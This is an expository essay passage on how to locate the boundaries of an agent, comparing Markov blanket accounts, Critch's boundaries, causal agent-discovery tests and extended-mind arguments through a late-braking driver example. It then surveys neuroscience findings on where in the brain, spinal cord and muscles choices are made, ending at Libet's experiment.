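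The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to mark off living things from their surroundings. His free energy principle holds, roughly, that anything alive stays alive by keeping to the states that are normal for its kind. In a 2013 simulation, he let particles drift in a soup and recorded which ones affected which electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, then identified the particles that affected them, the particles they affected, and any others that affected those. These particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane.

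In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticise the membrane example. The forces in Friston's simulation worked only at short range, so only neighbouring particles could affect the inside. Friston also left out the mechanical forces between particles when he recorded which ones affected which, and gave no reason. Most importantly, he had to decide which particles were inside before he could find the blanket, and he would have found a different blanket if he had started from different particles.

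### Hohwy's spinal cord and Clark's many blankets

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks one blanket matters more than the others. He writes that the mind begins at the receptors that deliver sensory input and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about the body, "mainly in the spinal cord". On the theory he defends, the brain moves a leg by predicting how the leg will feel, and the body then makes the prediction come true. The driver's leg muscles are outside the mind's boundary, along with the van and the cyclist.

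Hohwy's reason, given in *The self-evidencing brain*, is that an evidentiary boundary separates the brain from the causes of its input, including causes in the rest of the body, and the brain can only infer what lies beyond it. If a demon fed the driver's nerves exactly the signals that an empty crossing produces, the driver would have no way to notice. Hohwy takes an equally strict view in the later *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, where he describes a mind that is active only within itself, "blanketed behind our sensory organs".

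But the argument about evidence works at every link. The visual cortex receives signals from the eye only through the optic nerve, so a demon at the optic nerve could feed it false signals just as well. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a similar point from the philosopher Michael Anderson, that if we say the brain has access only to the last cause before it, we can always find a later one, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Hohwy's boundary may be a good place to study perception, but the need to infer what lies outside it doesn't make it unique.

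In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark accepts the idea of Markov blankets but denies that any one of them is special. A person's cells have their own blankets, and so do the organs that contain them. Which blanket to emphasise depends on what we want to explain. Blankets also change over time. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, while the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar, so the animal survives even though no single blanket lasts through its life. Clark thinks people change in a similar way when they start to use spectacles or a cane. If an artificial lens let someone see infrared, the place where it met living tissue would matter only for surgery, and the lens would extend what counts as that person's evidence.

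*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, 2019) also uses blankets to argue against Hohwy. It concludes that the mind's boundary is nested, exists at several scales, and sometimes takes in objects around the person. Three separate applications of the same formula therefore give the spinal cord, a movable boundary, and a nest of boundaries that can extend past the skin. The formula is consistent with all three, so other assumptions must account for the differences.

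### Reading a statistical tool as a physical edge

Bruineberg and colleagues make this their main objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges in the world. A Pearl blanket describes which variables in the model help to predict which others. Statisticians have used Pearl blankets successfully for decades, but that doesn't show that Friston blankets exist.

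They illustrate the gap with the knee jerk. A patient's leg kicks when spinal neurons fire, and those neurons fire either because a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or because the patient's brain sends a command. If we treat the brain's command as internal, the hammer is part of the blanket around the brain, because it also causes the command's effect, the spinal firing. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, their effect is the leg's movement. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it, so that person's kick is part of the blanket. The definition treats every cause of an effect alike, so it can't separate a part of the patient from something that only acts on the patient. Likewise, if a passenger can shove the driver's knee, the shove is part of the blanket around the driver's muscles.

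The article appeared with more than thirty commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but think it is too sharp, and propose a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real things. This is reasonable, since a blanket that shows up in every good model of an animal, at many levels of detail, is a better candidate for a real edge than one that disappears when somebody adds a variable. But they would still need to show that the driver has such a blanket, and the chain above suggests that the driver has several. Other commentaries were harsher. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't achieve what supporters of the free energy principle expect of them.

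*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) raises a different problem: living things constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries. The driver sheds skin and breathes out carbon that was part of the body a minute ago, so a stable blanket would fit a machine better than an animal. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, a post on LessWrong, adds that rocks, which nobody considers agents, have clear edges that last longer than those of living things.

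### Agents that move

Abram Demski once thought that movement alone was enough to rule out Markov blankets as agent boundaries. His *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) gives the argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. It uses a causal diagram of the physical world with a variable for each place at each moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. We can draw one around an agent that stands still or moves at a known speed in a known direction. But if the agent's path depends on what it meets, no fixed set of variables contains all of the agent and nothing else.

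If the driver sees the cyclist in time, the van stops short of the crossing, and a moment later the space on the far side contains only air. If not, the van and driver are in that space. The variable for that space is therefore part of the surroundings in the first case and part of the driver in the second. Finding out which case occurred doesn't settle where the variable belongs, because a Markov blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone learns the variables' values. A modeller could use a single variable for "the driver, wherever the driver is", but only after identifying the driver by some other means.

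A commenter named John answered that Demski's idea of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket can be any variable that makes one part of the world independent of another once we know its value, even if it isn't a set of points in the original diagram. Demski spelled out how this could work for a moving person. We define quantities such as the temperature of the person's skin or the light falling on it, and calculate them from the full state of the world, wherever the skin is. These quantities could form a blanket around the person, and someone could know that they did without knowing where the person was.

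Demski accepted the point and published the post with a note saying that he no longer endorsed it. He explained that he had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He also mentioned a problem with the reply. If the variables no longer correspond to parts of a causal diagram, it is hard to tell which are inputs and which are outputs, and people who look for agents usually want to know that. John granted that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski withdrew the claim that an agent's boundary can't be a blanket, but his argument still works against anyone who hopes to find the agent by looking for blankets in a physical description, because a variable such as "skin temperature" is only useful to someone who can already recognise skin.

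One way round this is to have a program do the recognising. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), Beck and Ramstead describe an algorithm that tracks many small components and labels each as internal to an object, part of its boundary or part of its surroundings. It can change the labels over time, so an object can move or exchange matter and still count as the same one. They tried it on simple systems, including a burning fuse, where the burning region moves but the material doesn't. A burning fuse is not an agent, so the method finds objects in general, and another test is needed to pick out the agents among them.

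### Critch's directed blankets

The mathematician Andrew Critch, whose work Demski had partly in mind, keeps the inputs and outputs and gives up perfection. Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the complete state of the world into four parts:

- the viscera V, which is the inside of the system;
- the active boundary A, which the inside mostly controls;
- the passive boundary P, which the environment mostly controls;
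- the environment E.

For the driver, V might be the brain and organs, A the surface of the foot on the pedal, and P the surfaces of the eyes and skin. Influence should travel outwards through A and inwards through P. Critch measures how much takes some other route, using conditional mutual information, which gives in bits how much one thing reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. With a prime for the next moment, the two leaks at each step are

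infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict the system's next state once the system's present state is known. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Critch combines the values of each over time, for example by averaging. The boundary is perfect if both are zero.

Suppose the driver is holding the brake down, and in one second out of ten, with no warning, a pothole throws the foot off the pedal. The environment then determines something that the driver's own state does not, and the infiltration is about 0.47 bits per second. If potholes never moved the foot, it would be zero. This measure improves on a yes-or-no test because it lets us compare boundaries by how much they leak. Alcohol in the blood would leak through a boundary around the nervous system unless the analyst counted the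 blood vessels as part of P.

A low leak is too easy to achieve, because nothing can get in if we count the whole world as the inside. Critch therefore adds that the boundary and viscera together must carry out a decision-making process that maintains all these properties. A person does this by eating, healing and avoiding traffic, while a rock or a fuse fails the condition because it makes no decisions. In the driver's case, the condition probably favours the skin over the nerves, since a nervous system can't keep itself alive without the rest of the body. But the driver's cells, and perhaps the driver's employer, would also qualify, since Critch's examples of boundaries include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders.

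### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment instead of a search for a boundary. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by choosing right and 0.3 by choosing left. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will start choosing left.

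To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is. The experimenter then follows these steps.

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the rest fixed, and record which other mechanisms respond.
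2. Cut the effects of the variable whose mechanism responded, and repeat the change. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, its rule should stop responding to the cheese. A mechanism that still responds is doing so for some reason other than consequences.
3. Find out what the system wants, by cutting the effects of the variable that the experimenter changed. If finding cheese no longer depends on position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position was only a means. It still adjusts to changes in where the cheese is when nothing follows from finding it, so the cheese is the goal.

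A variable whose mechanism passes these checks is a decision. A thermostat fails because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained programs in the same way. A program that has stopped learning won't adapt to a change in its environment, but the training process would have produced a different program for a different environment.

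They don't discuss brains and muscles, but we can imagine the experiment. A mechanic swaps the brake and accelerator pedals in a van and tells the driver. The driver's brain starts to send different commands when a cyclist appears. The nerves still carry whatever commands they receive, and the muscles still respond to each nerve signal in the same way. A muscle does grow stronger under load, but the new effect of its pull on the van's speed doesn't change how it pulls. This test distinguishes the brain from the muscles, which the blanket formula couldn't do.

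The answer depends on how long the mechanic waits. In the first few seconds, a driver used to the old layout will probably press the wrong pedal, and so adapts no better than the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues measure the rule after learning has finished, which suits a mouse that can repeat the trial hundreds of times better than a driver who had one chance to avoid the cyclist.

The procedure's result also depends on which variables the tester includes, as Kenton and colleagues say. If a model leaves out the real decision, the procedure labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. With no variable for the brain, the nerve's behaviour seems to change when the pedals do, so the driver seems to decide at the nerve. If the model leaves out the nerve too, the driver seems to decide at the muscle. The tester can correct these errors by adding the brain and holding its rule fixed, because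 the nerve's behaviour then no longer changes with the pedals. With Markov blankets, adding the brain would only give the tester another blanket.

The agents that the test finds need not match bodies. One common design for a learning program has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the critic adapts to the rewards, so the test finds two agents in one program. In a less detailed model of the same program, it finds one. When a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, the test assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to fix it. The test would also treat a driver and a navigator as one agent if both cared only about reaching the depot safely.

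The procedure provably gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best available choice after any change and never switches between equally good choices without a reason. Human drivers break both assumptions. Even when they fail, the procedure can still find a decision if the tester makes changes that matter enough to the person, but it may also label something a decision that isn't one.

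### Density of interaction

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed in 1962 that complex systems usually divide into parts whose members affect one another strongly and affect other parts weakly. He imagined a building with well-insulated outer walls, thinner walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly between neighbouring cubicles, more slowly between rooms, and very slowly between the building and the street. Someone could therefore work out where the walls are from thermometer readings alone.

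The philosopher John Haugeland applied this idea to the mind in *Mind Embodied and Embedded* and found no good boundary at the skull. A good boundary has a narrow, well-defined connection across it, so that one could replace the part on the far side with another of the same type. But a huge number of nerve fibres connect the brain to the fingers, and the signals they carry are specific to one person's fingers. Haugeland doubted that any surgeon could reconnect his nerves to another person's hand and leave him able to type.

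The foot and the brake pedal have a much simpler connection, and people change vans easily, so this test seems to put the driver's boundary at the skin. But the driver also takes in a lot of information from the road, so the boundary depends on how much information counts as a dense connection. Suppose that each second the brain and leg exchange 1,000 units of information, the driver takes in 500 from the road, and the foot and pedal exchange 10. A threshold of 100 units groups the road with the driver but leaves out the pedal, while a threshold of 600 groups only the brain and leg. These invented figures give no reason to choose either threshold, and other measures, such as energy, could produce a different grouping.

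Haugeland was willing to include the road within the boundary. Someone can drive to San Jose by picking the right road and following it, without memorising a set of turns. Clark credits him with observing that the boundaries of thinking need not be those of metabolism. This seems right about how people find their way, but it would be odd to say that the road took part in deciding whether to brake.

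Friston's simulation also relied on density. The blanket formula doesn't provide a starting point, so he chose the eight most closely connected particles as the inside.

### Optimisation at a distance

*Optimization at a Distance*, by John Wentworth, whose test for valid abstractions came up in connection with copies of a program, makes the exact edge of an agent less important. It suggests that agents typically steer things far away from themselves. Most of the detail gets lost between the agent and its distant target. Air molecules bounce off the driver's skin all day, and none of this affects whether a parcel reaches a house across town. Only a little of what the driver does makes a difference there, and roughly the same things matter whether we draw the line at the nerves, the skin or the van.

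This works well for a delivery. Thousands of different combinations of muscle movements get the parcel to the door, and an observer who wants to know why it arrived can ignore them. But the collision is a few metres and about a second away, so the difference between a weak press and a hard one still affects the outcome, and the position of the line matters again. The proposal explains why people can usually talk about agents without settling where they end, but it helps less with the cases that raise the question. An analyst also has to define what counts as far, and could measure distance in metres, seconds or causal steps.

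### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers proposed another test, the parity principle. Roughly, if something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, we should call it thinking. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes, whereas Inga finds her way there from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, and that his belief was in the notebook.

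Clark and Chalmers limited the claim to standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them. They also required that Otto constantly rely on the notebook, have it easily to hand and trust what it says. A driver who can't recall any of the day's addresses but has them all on a phone comes close to meeting these conditions. The van's brakes don't qualify, because nobody would call squeezing a brake disc thinking even if it happened in the head.

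Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a process can depend closely on something without that thing being part of it. A pencil doesn't start thinking that two and two make four when a mathematician writes with it. They also want an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that such a process must involve states that have meaning in their own right. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people agreed on how to read it.

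Experiments don't seem able to settle where an agent ends. Clark describes one in which people pressed a button after reading sentences such as "your closest friend has just been hospitalized". Botox injections that stiffened their faces slowed their reading of emotional language. In a later study, increasing the feedback from the face sped up such reading. So the face affects the understanding of these sentences, but it could be either part of that understanding or an input to it, and both descriptions predict the same delay. Clark adds that Markov blankets don't help, because asking whether the face is inside the relevant blanket raises the same question.

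He responds to the charge that a notebook is too inert to be part of a mind by imagining aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they later have to inspect and interpret like anything else they see. He argues that we would count those images as part of the aliens' minds, so we have no good reason to exclude Otto's notebook for being fixed or needing to be read. This answers that objection effectively, but Adams and Aizawa can still say that the aliens' images have meaning of their own, or that images without such meaning aren't part of the aliens' thinking either.

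Hohwy has a different objection, that the notebook would have to be inside one boundary and outside another, which would give us two overlapping agents where there seemed to be one. Clark answers that a person is a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary. Spectacles are inside the boundary while someone wears them and outside it while that person is looking for them. If that is right, we can say where the driver ends only for a particular time.

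### What the tests give for the driver

| Test | What the analyst supplies | Where the driver ends |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket formula | A causal diagram and a choice of what is inside | At the nerve, the muscle or the foot |
| Hohwy's blanket | The view that a mind is limited by its evidence | At the sense receptors and the spinal cord |
| Clark's blankets | A purpose and a time | Anywhere from a cell to the spectacles and beyond |
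| Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's blankets | A scale | At several nested rings, sometimes past the skin |
| Critch's directed blanket | A division into four parts and a tolerance for leaks | Probably at the skin, though the employer may also qualify |
| Kenton and colleagues' experiment | Variables and time to learn | At the brain, if the model includes it |
| Simon's and Haugeland's density | A measure and a threshold | At the skin, or out along the road |
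| Wentworth's optimisation at a distance | A target and a measure of distance | At no exact point |
| Parity principle | A judgement about what would count as thinking | At the brain, plus the phone with the addresses |

The pedal experiment is the most useful of these tests for the late braking, because somebody could carry it out and its result bears on whether to retrain the driver or repair the leg. But the experiment has a single variable, "brain", for everything from the first response to the sight of the cyclist to the last signal on its way to the foot.

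## Where in the brain and body a choice is made

The pedal experiment treats the brain as a single variable, but neuroscientists can now record thousands of neurons at once while an animal chooses. This lets them investigate whether a particular part of the brain makes the decision. James argues that no part does, and that decisions don't cause actions. The recordings give a good deal of support to the first claim but little to the second.

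### James's argument

Many theories of simple decisions follow what the philosopher Susan Hurley called the "sandwich" model, which puts thinking between sensing and acting. In the driver's case, the eyes register the cyclist, a deciding stage weighs braking against carrying on, and a motor stage moves the foot. James, whose preprint has since appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, finds four assumptions behind this picture:

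- Sensing, deciding and acting are discrete stages.
- Each stage causes the next, in one direction only.
- The brain builds internal representations of the world and calculates with them.
- The deciding stage is volitional, meaning that it puts the person in control of the action.

James objects to all four. Attention and memory don't fit into any one stage. People also act in order to sense, as when a driver leans forward to see past a parked car, so sensing and acting affect each other. Most laboratory tasks hide this because the participant responds to a picture by pressing a button that can't change it. He thinks that constant feedback from the surroundings can replace internal representations, and that researchers use the word "representation" in too many ways for it to explain much. A volition stage that controls everything else looks like the "little man" again.

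People also do much of their selecting without noticing it. A diner who points to a dish on a menu has already made dozens of eye movements while reading, and the diner's torso muscles adjust as the arm extends. The diner deliberated about none of these movements, though each was one of many possible.

James's positive model is a robot that Rolf Pfeifer and Paul Verschure described in 1992. It has a few simple circuits. Roughly, they turn the robot towards anything a target sensor detects, and make it reverse and turn away when a collision sensor detects something. In an ordinary arena the robot moves around without trouble and doesn't follow the walls. If the experimenters put the targets in small alcoves along the walls, it starts to follow the walls, which makes the targets easier to find. None of its circuits contains a wall-following strategy, though an observer would naturally say that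 the robot had adopted one.

The robot shows that behaviour can look planned when no component does any planning. Indiana University reports that James considers this the simpler explanation of human behaviour too. We know what is in the robot because engineers built it, but only recordings and experiments can settle whether the brain also lacks a planning component. Even if it does, that would explain only the quick choices to which James limits his case. These probably include the thought "I can make it", but would not include a week spent wondering whether to leave the job.

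James's argument about causes uses an analogy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Shifting the parcels in a loaded van moves its centre of gravity, but nobody can shift the parcels by moving the centre of gravity, because it is only a description of how the mass is arranged. James holds that a decision is likewise only a description of activity in the nerves, and so can't move the foot. He compares this to stepping on something sharp. On his account, the nerves cause both the pain and the scream, even though the pain seems to cause the scream, and anaesthetising the foot removes both.

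### Whether a missing stage leaves decisions without effects

Deciding can have effects even if no part of the brain is devoted to it. The robot reaches its targets by following the wall, although none of its circuits is a wall-follower. A traffic jam can make a driver late even though it isn't located in any one car. Something spread over many parts can be a cause as long as the outcome would have been different without it.

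The anaesthetic doesn't support James's account either. Blocking the nerves would remove both the pain and the scream whether the nerves caused each separately, as in his diagram, or caused the pain, which then caused the scream. We could distinguish these explanations only by intervening on the pain alone.

James would probably say that no such intervention is possible, since a decision or a pain is a description of the activity and can't vary independently of it. This creates a difficulty for his own diagram, because cause and effect have to be distinct, as in the earlier example of saying "Hello" and saying it loudly. The arrangement of the parcels fixes the van's centre of gravity at once, with no process in between, which is different from the way a shove causes a parcel to slide. If a decision relates to nervous activity as the centre of gravity relates to the parcels, it isn't a separate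 effect of the activity, and the comparison with two effects of a common cause fails. One could then say that the decision is the activity under another name, and therefore that it moves the foot, since the activity certainly does.

In his second analogy, a university calls in the state police during a protest. He says that, strictly speaking, the university can't cause anything because it is an abstraction, and that the president, a real person, called in the police. But a president is made of cells much as a university is made of people and buildings, and it is hard to see why the search for the real cause should stop at the president. If it has to continue down to the cells, it will rule out nearly all the causes people cite, including most of those in neuroscience. Philosophers have argued at length over whether mental states can be causes in a physical world, and the absence of a deciding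 module doesn't settle that argument.

### Possible movements in competition

If the brain has no deciding stage, it still has to make one movement rather than another. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis explains how. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make available, such as driving through a gap in traffic. According to the hypothesis, the brain begins to prepare several available movements at once. These preparations inhibit one another, and anything relevant, such as a reward or a rule, can strengthen or weaken them until one wins.

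Cisek and John Kalaska tested part of this in monkeys in 2005. A monkey saw two coloured targets in different directions, then had to wait for a colour cue that showed which one to reach for. During the wait, two groups of cells in the premotor cortex, an area that helps to prepare movements, were active at the same time, one for each direction. When the cue came, activity for the correct direction rose and activity for the other fell. Under a sandwich model, the motor areas should not have been involved until the monkey knew where to reach.

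In *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, Cisek and Kalaska (2010) contrast this approach with the usual division into perceptual, cognitive and motor stages. It particularly suits choices that animals make while moving. As Cisek and Pastor-Bernier point out, the options and their drawbacks then change from moment to moment with the layout of the surroundings, so an animal has to specify, evaluate, select and even carry out actions in parallel. The driver is in this position, since each metre the van travels makes a gentle stop less feasible and a hard one more urgent. Preparations for braking and for carrying on would presumably both be under way before the foot moves.

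On this hypothesis, decisions happen in the same tissue that prepares the movement. The activity there may still be fairly simple to describe. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* reports that neurons in this area of the primate brain, although they fire in very different patterns, all reflect one changing quantity that predicts the animal's choice. Theorists have also proposed that deciding and executing are two modes of a single system. Thura, Cabana and colleagues investigate this proposal in *Unified neural dynamics of decisions and actions in the cerebral cortex*, using recordings from three areas of the monkey cortex. Under that proposal, the change from deciding to acting would be marked by when the system switches modes rather than by a boundary between places in the brain.

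### Recordings from the whole brain

Until recently, researchers recorded from a few brain areas they already suspected, so they could easily have missed a decider elsewhere. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from almost the whole brain. Twelve laboratories working together as the International Brain Laboratory trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

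The patch was sometimes faint, and on some trials it was invisible. But for 20 to 100 trials at a time, it had an 80% chance of being on one particular side, so a mouse could also use recent experience to choose. The mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those without a visible patch.

The laboratories inserted recording probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units, many of which mix signals from several neurons, and identified 75,708 well-isolated single neurons. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it, even when the patch and the favoured side were the same. Only 0.5% responded to the side of the patch in the tenth of a second after it appeared.

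Neurons in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum signalled the coming choice before the wheel moved, so they can't have been responding to the feel of the turn. Some of the strongest signals came from the midbrain and hindbrain, which many textbooks associate with carrying out movements. Signals in much of the cortex were weaker. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out any model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces the behaviour.

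That is strong evidence against a single deciding region, at least in mice doing this task, but it doesn't show that all those regions decide. If every desk in the driver's depot has a copy of the day's schedule, finding a copy on one desk doesn't show who wrote it. Likewise, some of the signals could be copies of a command the brain had already issued. Experimenters have sometimes silenced a region with clear choice signals and found that the animal behaved much as before. Meshulam and colleagues say they can't tell whether the different systems make different contributions.

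Brain regions may do different jobs in a decision even when researchers can read the choice from nearly all of them. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) compared two areas of the monkey brain during decisions that combined visual motion with expected reward. They argue that an area's function depends more on how it combines different kinds of information than on whether the information is there.

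Training also affects how widely the signals spread. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024), mice watched stripes drift across a screen and had to keep still until the stripes changed speed. The team recorded about 15,000 cells in 51 regions, according to The Transmitter's *Widely distributed brain areas sync to orchestrate decisions in rodents*. In trained mice, most areas contained a few neurons that accumulated evidence about the speed, and these neurons also drove the preparation to move. In untrained mice, activity related to the stripes stayed within the visual system. An experienced driver's response to a cyclist may therefore involve more of the brain than a beginner's, though nobody has made such recordings in drivers.

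### The moment of commitment

A brain can settle on a choice at a particular time even if no single region makes the decision. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* describes how researchers looked for that time in rats weighing up streams of clicks. The activity of hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum was dominated first by the incoming sounds and then by its own internal dynamics. The researchers estimated when this change occurred on each trial and called this moment the neurally inferred time of commitment.

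They then checked the rats' behaviour and found that clicks before the change affected the rat's choice and clicks after it did not, as expected if the change marks commitment. The time of the change varied widely between trials and had no fixed relation to the start of the sounds or to the response, so the change isn't just a delayed reaction to the sounds starting or an early part of the response.

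The same laboratory later recorded from three rats, using eight probes at once in each. The sign of commitment appeared in many areas but earliest in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. Carlos Brody, who led the work, suggested to The Transmitter that this area may be where forming a decision ends and executing it begins. Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist who was not involved, warned that three animals is a small sample and that small, unnoticed movements, such as a tail twitch, could have affected the signals.

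These results support half of what James says. Nobody has found a separate stage between sensing and acting, and the clearest sign of a decision appears first in a motor area. But the change is a physical event that alters what can influence the animal afterwards. James could reply that this event is one of his neural mechanisms and that the decision proper is the experience that goes with it. No one can check this in a rat, and in the driver's case it would mean that the event that settled the late braking was not the decision to brake late, which is a strange use of the word "decision".

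In *No Central Executive?*, Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues, including Cisek (2025), review how this field's view has changed. Earlier studies described a hierarchy in which each brain area passes its result to the next one up. Newer studies point to a "heterarchy", in which many areas influence one another and none controls the rest. The review looks for a way to keep the mathematical simplicity of the older account. None of this implies that decisions have no effect.

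### Deciding as something a person does

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, counts deciding as an action. On her account, people act when they select, revise or withhold an intention, even if no muscle moves. She distinguishes control over decisions, over bodily movements and over outcomes, and thinks researchers have neglected decisions.

Kong supports this with several kinds of neural evidence. Activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex changes as people form and update intentions. Choosing engages networks in which alternatives compete, much as movements do. Experimenters have also recorded signals like those that precede a movement when people made purely mental decisions, or prepared to move and then held back.

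This is largely the same overlap between deciding and moving that James relies on. He infers that the brain only senses and acts, without any deciding, while she infers that deciding is a kind of acting. The overlap alone is compatible with both conclusions, and Kong doesn't claim that decisions have their own neural system.

In one of the experiments Kong proposes, researchers would use magnetic stimulation to disturb areas at the front of the brain that help to form intentions. She predicts that people would feel less strongly that they had made the decision, while their control over the movement and its effects would stay about the same. She reports no results yet. This result would show that the experience of deciding can vary on its own, but it would not count against James, because his diagram would lead us to expect that the experience could fade while the movement went ahead as usual.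 A better test of Kong's view would be to disturb the commitment and check whether the choice itself changed.

### What the spinal cord contributes

Signals from the brain to an arm or leg pass through the spinal cord, which Hohwy treats as the place where the mind ends. In the traditional picture, the cord relays commands and adds some crude reflexes. One is the stretch reflex, such as the knee jerk, in which a muscle contracts when something suddenly lengthens it.

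*Spinal stretch reflexes support efficient hand control* (Weiler, Gribble and Pruszynski, 2019) reports that these reflexes are more sophisticated than they seem. Volunteers held one hand at a target while a robotic device bumped the arm, rotating the elbow and wrist together. The researchers measured the muscles' electrical activity between about 20 and 50 milliseconds after the bump. A signal takes longer than that to reach the cortex and return, so a response in this window must come from the spinal cord.

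In the experiment, the reflex at the elbow depended on how the wrist moved as well as on how far the elbow muscles had lengthened. A simple stretch reflex would depend only on the lengthening. When the bump stretched the elbow muscles by the same amount, they responded more strongly if the wrist's rotation carried the hand further from the target than if it brought the hand back towards it. The researchers then had people hold the arm the other way up, so that the same wrist rotation moved the hand in the opposite direction, and the pattern of reflexes reversed.

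The spinal cord therefore combines information from two joints in a way that helps keep the hand in position. This resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for, since the response changed when its effect on the hand changed. But the volunteers, not their spinal cords, had agreed to keep the hand at the target. The brain may also adjust the reflex in advance when a person takes up a new posture. The timing doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the correction itself came from the spinal cord.

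If a pothole jolts the delivery driver's leg, circuits in the spinal cord could start to correct the foot's position before the brain can respond. Those circuits couldn't have started the braking, because nothing in the leg can detect a cyclist. Criminal law doesn't count reflexes as voluntary acts, and this experiment gives courts little reason to change that, because a reflex can serve a goal without the person choosing that particular movement.

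### What muscles and bones contribute

Muscles can correct a movement without a nerve signal. A contracted muscle's physical make-up lets it resist stretching immediately, while the fastest reflex takes at least 20 milliseconds. Researchers use the term "morphological computation" for the part of behaviour that a body's shape and material produce and that a controller would otherwise have to produce. "Computation" is a rather loose term here, since a spring also resists stretching.

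One way to measure it, from work by Keyan Ghazi-Zahedi and Nihat Ay, uses the conditional mutual information that Critch also uses for leaks through a boundary:

MC = I(W′ ; W | A)

W is the present state of the body and its surroundings, W′ is their next state, and A is the controller's command. The formula measures, in bits, how much the present state helps predict the next one for someone who already knows the command. Suppose a leg has two equally likely positions, bent and straight. MC is 0 if the leg's next position always matches the command, 1 bit if the leg always stays as it is whatever the command, and somewhere in between for real legs.

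In 2016, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues applied the measure to computer models of hopping. A leg with a realistic, nonlinear muscle scored higher than a leg with an electric motor, so more of each hop came from the body rather than the commands. Daniel Haeufle and colleagues had calculated in 2014 how much information a controller needs to keep a simulated leg hopping. The muscle-driven leg needed 32 bits and the motor-driven leg 660. Both results come from models, but they help explain how an animal with slow nerves can run over rough ground.

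A system can score high on the first measure without being an agent. A stone rolling downhill has no controller, so everything predictable about its path counts as morphological computation. Even lifelike movement can occur without a controller. *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes* (Beal et al., 2006) describes a dead trout placed in flowing water behind a cylinder that shed a regular series of whirlpools. The trout's flexible body flapped in time with the whirlpools, took enough energy from them to overcome its own drag, and moved upstream.

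The fish had no brain activity, and therefore made no decision and had no reflex or muscle contraction, yet an onlooker would have said it was swimming. A live trout in the same place might make nearly the same movements, but it had to get there and could also leave. A movement alone therefore doesn't show how much an agent contributed to it. Observers have to know what would have happened under other conditions, such as without the cylinder. Similarly, the driver's foot could rest on the pedal through its own weight, and no one would infer from that pressure that the driver had chosen to brake.

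### Libet's clock

Studies of where choices are made find contributions from the brain, the spinal cord and the muscles. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet studied when they are made, and his 1983 experiment is still the best-known evidence that the brain starts an action before the person decides on it. Participants watched a spot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

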